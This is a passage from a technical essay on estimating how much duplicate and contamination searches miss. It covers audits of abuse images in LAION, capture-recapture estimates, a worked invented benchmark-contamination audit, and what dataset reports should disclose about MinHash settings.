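| PhotoDNA on images with high "unsafe" scores | Exact and slightly changed copies of listed images | Copies with low scores, and dead links |
| PhotoDNA on nearest neighbours | Copies that the first selection had passed over | Copies unlike any confirmed match, and dead links |
| Exact hashes stored with the dataset | Listed images whose links had died | Copies that were not identical files |
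| Classifier from the child-safety group Thorn | Possible abuse images on no list | Images that it scored too low |

Nearest-neighbour search improved the blocking but still relied on PhotoDNA for verification, so both passes missed any copy beyond PhotoDNA's threshold.

The audit found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside parties validated 1,008. Thiel's report, as quoted by 404 Media, calls the result "inherently a significant undercount" and gives four reasons. Industry hash lists are incomplete (the unlisted loss), and the "unsafe" classifier has limited accuracy (a blocking loss). The other two reasons, dead links and the lack of LAION's original images, mean that the audit could not check part of the population, and a model may have been trained in 2022 on images that nobody could download in 2023.

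In the interview with Hendrix, Thiel said that about 30% of the links checked were dead, so the true number was probably at least 30% higher. If abuse images had disappeared at the same rate as the rest, the true number would be $1/0.7$ times the count, or 43% higher, but Thiel expected them to disappear faster. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the total could be two to five times what the audit found, which would put the audit's recall over all abuse images at 20–50%.

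For the cleaned re-release in 2024, LAION searched only for exact hash matches. It had hashed the images in early 2023, so it could check those whose links no longer worked and didn't have to open any images. C3P and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline, supplied 16.2 million hashes, and Thiel supplied 3,114 more. LAION removed the 2,236 links that matched.

LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on the number of links to potential abuse images known to its partners, because many of the links are probably dead. That bound is reasonable for exact copies, but it does not cover unlisted images or altered copies of listed ones. Altered copies are also known material, but exact hashes cannot find them.

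LAION also reasons that about 1,228 of the matched links were dead, because Stanford validated only 1,008 live ones. This assumes that Stanford's search found every live link. Some of the 1,228 could be live links that Stanford missed.

As a further precaution, LAION removed about 65 million samples that had a high "unsafe" score and suspicious keywords. This may have removed altered and unlisted abuse images too. LAION describes the score cut-off, 0.95, as the lowest score among the identified matches, but its chronology mentions 92 samples from Thiel with lower scores. LAION could measure this filter's recall on the links that matched C3P's list, because it searched for those regardless of score.

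A dataset that has already been filtered still needs to be checked. *From Pixels to Prose* (2024) describes PixelProse, a collection of captioned images drawn from several existing datasets. Its developers ran PhotoDNA on the images from one of them, CommonPool, and removed 92 matches. They did not run it on the others because industrial tools had already filtered them, which assumes that those tools had high recall.

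### Estimating recall without seeing the material

An organisation that may legally hold the images can run a reference-set test and publish only the totals. Dalins and colleagues, two of whom worked for the Australian Federal Police, tested PDQ on 225,887 images from ten real investigations. They converted each image to a randomly chosen file format and measured the distance between the two versions. The distance was within the threshold of 30 in 99.96% of cases, so about 90 copies would have been missed. This is strong evidence about changes of format, but the test did not cover other differences between copies. It also could not detect failures to download an image or look up its hash, because it measured distances directly and did not run a search.

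Harmless stand-in images let anyone repeat a test, but the result depends on how well the images represent the real material. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel chose faces partly because abuse images often contain them. They asked organisations with access to real material for an independent test, but had received no positive response when they submitted the paper. Their miss rates may be too high for an audit of copies, because they also counted different photographs with very similar poses as matches, which a search for copies need not find. Earlier studies had reported that PhotoDNA detected more than 99% of matches at the same thresholds, so the definition of a match may explain part of the gap.

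Stand-ins are more useful for testing a whole pipeline. The auditor can put the hashes of 1,000 harmless photographs on a separate test list, plant copies of the photographs in the raw corpus, and count how many the scan reports. This planted-copy test, described earlier, would catch failed downloads, damaged files and faulty lookups without anyone handling illegal material. It can't measure how much real copies tend to differ from their originals. I have not seen a developer publish such a test for harmful images.

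Two organisations can also compare their matches and publish only three numbers: how many each found and how many they share. These are enough for the two-search capture-recapture estimate. LAION's totals come close to providing them. C3P's hashes matched 1,129 links, Stanford's 1,714 and the IWF's 18. The sum is 2,861, but there were only 2,236 different links, so the lists overlapped. Depending on how many of the 18 were unique to the IWF, C3P and Stanford shared between 607 and 625 links. The estimated total is then

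$$\frac{1{,}129 \times 1{,}714}{625} \approx 3{,}100 \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{1{,}129 \times 1{,}714}{607} \approx 3{,}190$$

which would mean that about 900 links escaped both lists.

I would not rely on this estimate. According to LAION, Stanford used the same C3P information, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. But hotlines work to take listed images offline, and most of Stanford's searches could reach only live links, so the two lists may have tended to catch different links. That would bias the estimate the other way, and the totals don't show which bias is stronger. The estimate also leaves out every altered copy, since LAION compared only exact hashes. A better comparison would run two different perceptual hashes on the same images with the same list, although both may tend to miss the same copies.

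The most direct evidence would come from cleared staff reviewing a sample of items just beyond the threshold, stratified by distance from the nearest listed image. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026) says proper quality assurance is likely to require some human review of undetected content, and names stratified sampling as one source of such content. Suppose a PDQ search reports everything within a distance of 30, and staff review all of those items and 1,000 from each of the next two strata.

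| Distance | Items | Reviewed | Copies of listed images | Estimated copies in stratum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 31–40 | 20,000 | 1,000 | 40 | 800 |
| 41–50 | 400,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Recall for copies within a distance of 50 is about 86% (5,000/5,800). By the rule of three, the last stratum could contain up to 1,200 copies, which would reduce recall to 71%. Copies at greater distances would reduce it further, and they are as hard to sample as the rejected pairs of a text search.

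Reviewers should compare each item with the listed image and record harmful images that are not copies in a separate column. Those images belong to the unlisted loss, and counting them as missed matches would underestimate the search's recall. The draft guidance makes this separation harder because it defines a false negative as illegal content that the technology "was intended to detect under its current configuration". A provider could read this as excluding every copy beyond the chosen threshold, in which case the search in the example would have no false negatives.

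Reviewing such images can harm reviewers, so the sample should be as small as the required precision allows. But Amazon has already arranged human review of more than a million flagged items. Reviewing another 2,000 from beyond the threshold would add less than 0.2% to that work and provide the first direct evidence of what the scan missed.

### Removing text on request

Requests to remove text usually start from a web address or a flagged document. Deleting only the text at that address leaves copies on other sites, so the developer should treat the document like an item on a list of known harmful content and search for it by containment. Auditors can usually read the text, so they can sample requests as they would benchmark items and report the share for which no copy remains.

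Removing content from its source website is not enough either. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) describes a person who found their medical records through LAION-5B and asked for their removal. A LAION author replied that the hosting website was responsible, since the dataset contained only links. Deleting the images from the website would stop new downloads but leave them in copies of the dataset that developers had already downloaded. The same is true of text already in a training corpus.

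## Combining the estimates in one audit report

An auditor who tests a search in several ways gets several recall figures, which cover different losses and often disagree. The hypothetical audit below shows how to combine them into one statement and which part of the result to report outside the confidence interval.

### An invented audit from start to finish

Suppose an auditor searches 5 billion web documents for 10,000 benchmark questions. A match is a question paired with a document that a careful reader would say contains it. The main search is a word search that compares a question with a document only if they share a run of eight words. This blocking rule selects 12,000 of the $5 \times 10^{13}$ pairs. Reviewers read all 12,000 in about 100 hours and confirm 8,200 matches, so any loss of recall comes from the blocking rule.

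The auditor then searches the same documents by comparing embeddings of short passages. This embedding search returns 6,150 of the 8,200 matches, plus 200,000 pairs that blocking had rejected. Reviewers label a random 3,000 of these in another 25 hours and find 12 matches. The estimated number of missed matches is

$$200{,}000 \times \frac{12}{3{,}000} = 800$$

The 95% interval for a count of 12 runs from about 6.2 to 21, which scales up to between 410 and 1,400 missed matches. Recall is therefore

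$$\frac{8{,}200}{8{,}200 + 800} \approx 0.91$$

with an interval from 0.85 to 0.95.

This interval accounts only for random variation in the auditor's sample of 3,000 pairs. Each label stands for about 67 pairs, so a few labelling errors can change the estimate noticeably. If three of the 12 matches were false, the estimate would fall to 600 missed matches and recall would rise to 0.93. If the reviewers had instead overlooked three garbled copies, there would be 1,000 missed matches and recall would be 0.89. Someone other than the original reviewers should recheck all 12 matches and a sample of the rejections.

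### The pairs that neither search selected

The figure of 0.91 assumes that the other $5 \times 10^{13}$ pairs contain no matches. The table shows what happens if they do.

| Match rate among the remaining pairs | Further missed matches | Recall | 95% interval at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.91 | 0.85–0.95 |
| 2 in $10^{12}$ | 100 | 0.90 | 0.85–0.94 |
| 2 in $10^{11}$ | 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.77–0.85 |
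| 2 in $10^{10}$ | 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.42–0.44 |

The auditor can't determine which row is right by random sampling. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate of 2 in $10^{11}$ would take about $1.5 \times 10^{11}$ labels without a match, or more than 140,000 years of reading at 30 seconds per label.

Merging the rows into one wide interval, such as 0.77 to 0.95, would mislead readers into thinking that the true recall very probably lies inside it, when the auditor has no evidence that the third row is more likely than the fourth. The last row has the narrowest interval because the part the auditor sampled is a small part of the total in that row. The intervals measure sampling error, not uncertainty about which match rate is right.

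The auditor should instead report a sensitivity range, giving the recall under several stated assumptions. The overlap between the searches helps the auditor choose these assumptions. The embedding search found 75% of the word search's matches. If it also found 75% of the matches that blocking missed, about 270 more are among the remaining pairs, and recall is 0.88. Capture-recapture estimates usually put recall too high when both searches rely on similar wording, so 270 is a reasonable low end for the range. A total of 1,000 is pessimistic but not far-fetched, because it would require somewhat stronger dependence ($\xi \approx 0.27$) than in the earlier example of two hash tables, where $\xi$ was about 0.35.

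It also helps to give the point at which the conclusion would change. Recall falls below 0.80 if the remaining pairs contain more than 1,250 matches, or one in 40 billion. The result might read:

> The search found 8,200 matches. Among the pairs selected by at least one of two searches, it missed an estimated 800 matches (95% interval 410 to 1,400). Its estimated recall among those pairs is therefore 0.91 (0.85 to 0.95). We did not sample the remaining 5 × 10¹³ pairs. If they contain 270 to 1,000 matches, estimated recall over all pairs is between 0.88 and 0.82. If they contain more than 1,250, it is below 0.80.

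The last two sentences use the central estimate of 800. If the true value is at the top of the estimate's interval, about 650 further matches would be enough to bring recall below 0.80.

The auditor can shrink the unmeasured region by comparing 500 random questions with the whole corpus, as described earlier. If 1,000 matches remain, about 50 of them should involve the sampled questions. With three-word shingles, the comparison would find copies whose scattered edits break every eight-word run, but it would miss translations, which would stay in the sensitivity range.

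### When the methods disagree

The table compares the main methods from earlier sections. The cost of comparing every pair comes from the test by Bore and colleagues, and the other costs are rough estimates.

| Method | Main assumption | Likely error in recall | Cost | Losses it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSH formula | The auditor knows how similar the true matches are | Too high if the similarities come from found pairs | Minutes | Pairs with no chance of comparison |
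| Every pair in a small corpus | The small corpus resembles the large one | Either direction | 5 days for 3 million documents | Copies below the threshold, effects of sharding |
| Planted copies | The edits resemble real ones | Usually too high | One run of the pipeline | Kinds of copy that nobody planted |
| Labelled reference set | The labels are complete and typical | Too high if reviewers started from the search's own results | Weeks of reading | Kinds of text that nobody labelled |
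| Labelled sample of another search's results | Reviewers judge correctly | Too high | A second search and about 3,000 labels | Matches that both searches miss |
| Random items against the whole corpus | The exhaustive comparison ranks true copies near the top | Slightly too high | One pass through the corpus and about 10,000 labels | Copies with little shared wording |
| Capture-recapture | The searches find matches independently | Usually too high, but too low with false matches | Two full searches | Matches that neither search can find |
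| Weighting by chance of selection | Every match had a known chance | Erratic when chances are small | A log of all candidates with exact similarities | Matches with almost no chance |
| Neighbour counts | Every item has exactly one match | Too low if many items have no copy | Candidate counts only | Differences between a lost match and an absent one |
| Review of scored pairs | Reviewers judge correctly | Too high if taken for total recall | A few thousand labels | Everything that blocking rejected |

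Suppose the auditor in the example also planted 1,000 copies and found 970 of them. That gives a recall of 0.97, with an interval from 0.96 to 0.98. This interval does not overlap with the labelled sample's interval of 0.85 to 0.95. Averaging the two recall estimates would give 0.94, which isn't the recall for any real set of matches.

The auditor should first check that the estimates use the same definition, unit and population. The four recall estimates for PatentsView, for example, cover different inventors and periods, so they don't contradict one another.

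If the definitions agree, the auditor should next read the missed matches. Perhaps 9 of the 12 are reworded questions, while the planted copies contained only typos and new footers. Each figure would then be right for its own kind of copy, and the auditor should plant some reworded questions and report recall separately for each kind. But if the 12 look like the planted copies, something is wrong with one of the tests. For example, the auditor may have planted the copies after text extraction, so they skipped a step that damages real pages.

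When neither check explains the gap, the auditor should not dismiss a low figure based on careful labels just because several others are higher, since most of the methods in the table tend to overstate recall. Before accepting the low figure, the auditor should rule out false matches and items with no copy in the corpus, the two common causes of an underestimate.

A biased reference set can still be useful. Binette and colleagues say that anyone who reports estimates from their PatentsView labels should acknowledge that the estimates may be optimistic. But they still consider the labels, which capture the algorithm's most visible errors, suitable for improving it.

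### Estimates with the same blind spot

Agreement between two recall estimates is evidence about a given kind of copy only if at least one estimate would have been lower if the search had missed that kind.

Kocur checked the split between training and test documents in the Polish corpus with two methods, MinHash and containment. After three rounds of moving overlapping documents back to the training side, MinHash found no candidate pairs, and the containment check found no test document with half or more of its shingles in the training text. The containment check can find short texts inside long ones, which MinHash often misses. Both methods can miss two editions of a book in different spelling, because the editions share few of the five-word shingles that both methods count. Kocur lists this as a limitation and warns that such leaks could make the models look better on the test data.

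The Armenian news corpus has a similar problem. After deduplication, Arakelyan and colleagues set aside three groups of 20,000 documents each and searched the training data for near-duplicates. They found matches for 0.045%, 0.010% and 0.005% of the documents, or 12 in all. But they used the same MinHash procedure that had just removed the duplicates, so a low count was almost guaranteed. The count shows that the release process worked as designed, but it is little help in estimating how many duplicates MinHash misses. A separate check for shared paragraphs of at least 13 tokens found 103. This is better evidence because that check could find a paragraph copied between otherwise different documents.

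In the invented audit, the word search and the embedding search use very different methods but read the same extracted text. If the extraction program dropped the tables from web pages, neither search could find a question inside a table, and their agreement would not reveal the loss. To test for this, the auditor can put a few questions in tables on raw web pages and run the whole pipeline on them.

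### When another blocking pass is worth its cost

A simple rule is to set the highest acceptable cost per match before looking at the results, and to run another pass only if

$$\frac{\text{computing cost} + \text{reviewing cost}}{\text{expected new matches}} < \text{highest acceptable cost per match}$$

The limit depends on the audit's purpose. Finding one missed abuse image may justify hours of work, while finding one extra copy of a product page may justify almost none.

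In the invented audit, the word search took reviewers about 44 seconds per match. Reading the rest of the 200,000 pairs from the embedding search would take about 1,640 hours and find about 790 more matches, or about two hours per match. Those pairs are not worth reading if the limit is 30 minutes per match.

Reading only part of the list may be worthwhile. Reading the 20,000 pairs with the highest similarity, a tenth of the list, would take 167 hours. If all 12 labeled matches were among those pairs, that would be about 13 minutes per match. Even if the 20,000 pairs contained only 410 matches, each would take 24 minutes, which is still under the limit. Some matches would probably remain in the rest of the list. None of the roughly 2,700 pairs labeled there was a match, which is consistent with up to about 200 matches remaining.

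The auditor should estimate the expected number of new matches from a trial, either a labelled sample like this one or a run on a few hundred listed items, rather than from the yield of earlier passes. In Winkler's census test, using all eleven blocking rules instead of the best five found only 616 more matches and left 1,350 unfound. A low yield shows that similar passes are no longer worth running, but a different kind of pass may still find many matches. The auditor should therefore stop only after trying at least one pass that uses different information, such as embeddings or web addresses, and finding that it too exceeds the cost limit. The sensitivity range should account for any matches that remain unfound.

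### What to report

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight language model with 501 billion parameters. For the examples used in the last stage of training, the developers give the similarity thresholds of their duplicate search but not the settings that determine its recall. Kocur gives the settings and the resulting chance of detection. The first column of the table lists what an audit report should state, and the other columns compare the invented audit and these two searches.

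| What to state | Invented audit | Kocur | Reflection AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match definition | The document contains the question, as a reader would judge | Jaccard similarity of 0.8 or more on five-word shingles | Jaccard similarity of 0.95 or more on seven-character shingles, or 0.80 if either text belongs to an evaluation |
| Unit | Question–document pairs | Documents removed | Training examples |
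| Settings | Shared run of eight words | 64 hash functions, 8 bands of 8, random seed | MinHash LSH, without bands or signature length |
| Exclusions | Text lost in extraction | Editions in different spelling, overlap below the threshold | Paraphrases, translations, short questions in long documents |
| Reference sets | 1,000 planted copies | Containment test on 2,944 documents | None |
| Labels | 12,000 candidates and 3,000 rejected pairs | None | None |
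| Estimates and intervals | Recall 0.91 (0.85–0.95) | Chance of detection 0.77 at a similarity of 0.8 and 0.99 at 0.9, without an estimate of recall | None |
| Unmeasured regions | $5 \times 10^{13}$ pairs, with a sensitivity range | Described, without an estimate of their matches | Described, without an estimate of their matches |

Reflection AI acknowledges that its search may miss pairs above the threshold, but it doesn't report the number of bands or their size, which a reader needs to tell whether the search misses few of these pairs or nearly all of them. Using two thresholds adds to the uncertainty. If the developers tuned the search for 0.95, with 5 bands of 25 for instance, it would keep only about 2% of pairs at a similarity of 0.80, where they look for leaked test questions. With 16 bands of 8, it would keep 95% of those pairs.

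Kocur's report calls the 418 documents that MinHash removed a lower bound on duplication. The containment test flagged 6% of the documents it checked, which would come to about 18,000 across the whole corpus, more than 40 times as many. Most of these would not count as duplicates at the 0.8 threshold, but an auditor who cares about partial copying needs the larger number.

Other reports show why the details matter:

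- **Settings.** Yang and colleagues list what defines a MinHash search: the shingles, the signature length, the number of bands, the values per band, and the rule for what happens when bands match. A report should also describe how the program cleaned the text. In *CMASS* (2026), which analyses duplicates in a web corpus called ClimbMix, two of the twenty largest groups of exact duplicates contain the same visible text and differ by one byte of white space.
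- **Detection probabilities.** *CMASS* gives a "candidate recall" of 99.81% at a similarity of 0.7, which follows from its 73 bands of 7. That figure is not a recall over all copies, since the same settings would keep only 44% of pairs at 0.5.
- **Inputs as well as results.** *SomaliWeb v1* misstates its detection probability at 0.50 as well as at 0.80, giving 0.632 where its formula gives 0.644. Readers can correct both because the report includes the bands. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues give no probability, but a reader can calculate it from their bands.
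- **Results by type of document.** In ClimbMix, 19.68% of documents shorter than 32 tokens have an exact duplicate, compared with 0.32% of those longer than 16,384 tokens. A single figure for the whole corpus would hide this difference.

Developers also need to publish the recall figures they already have. For Beam's main training data, Reflection AI removed any document that contained at least 30% of the 13-token shingles of a test item. The company chose this rule after experiments on precision and recall, but doesn't report either figure.

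The developers do report recall for another part of the pipeline, a filter that catches scanned pages on which the text-recognition model repeated itself. Such pages are rare, so the developers sampled more heavily where they expected faulty pages and weighted each sampled page by the inverse of its chance of selection. The filter caught 92.0% of the faulty pages and 99.3% of the severe cases. Pages are much easier to sample than pairs, but the same weighting would work for pairs returned by a second, looser duplicate search.
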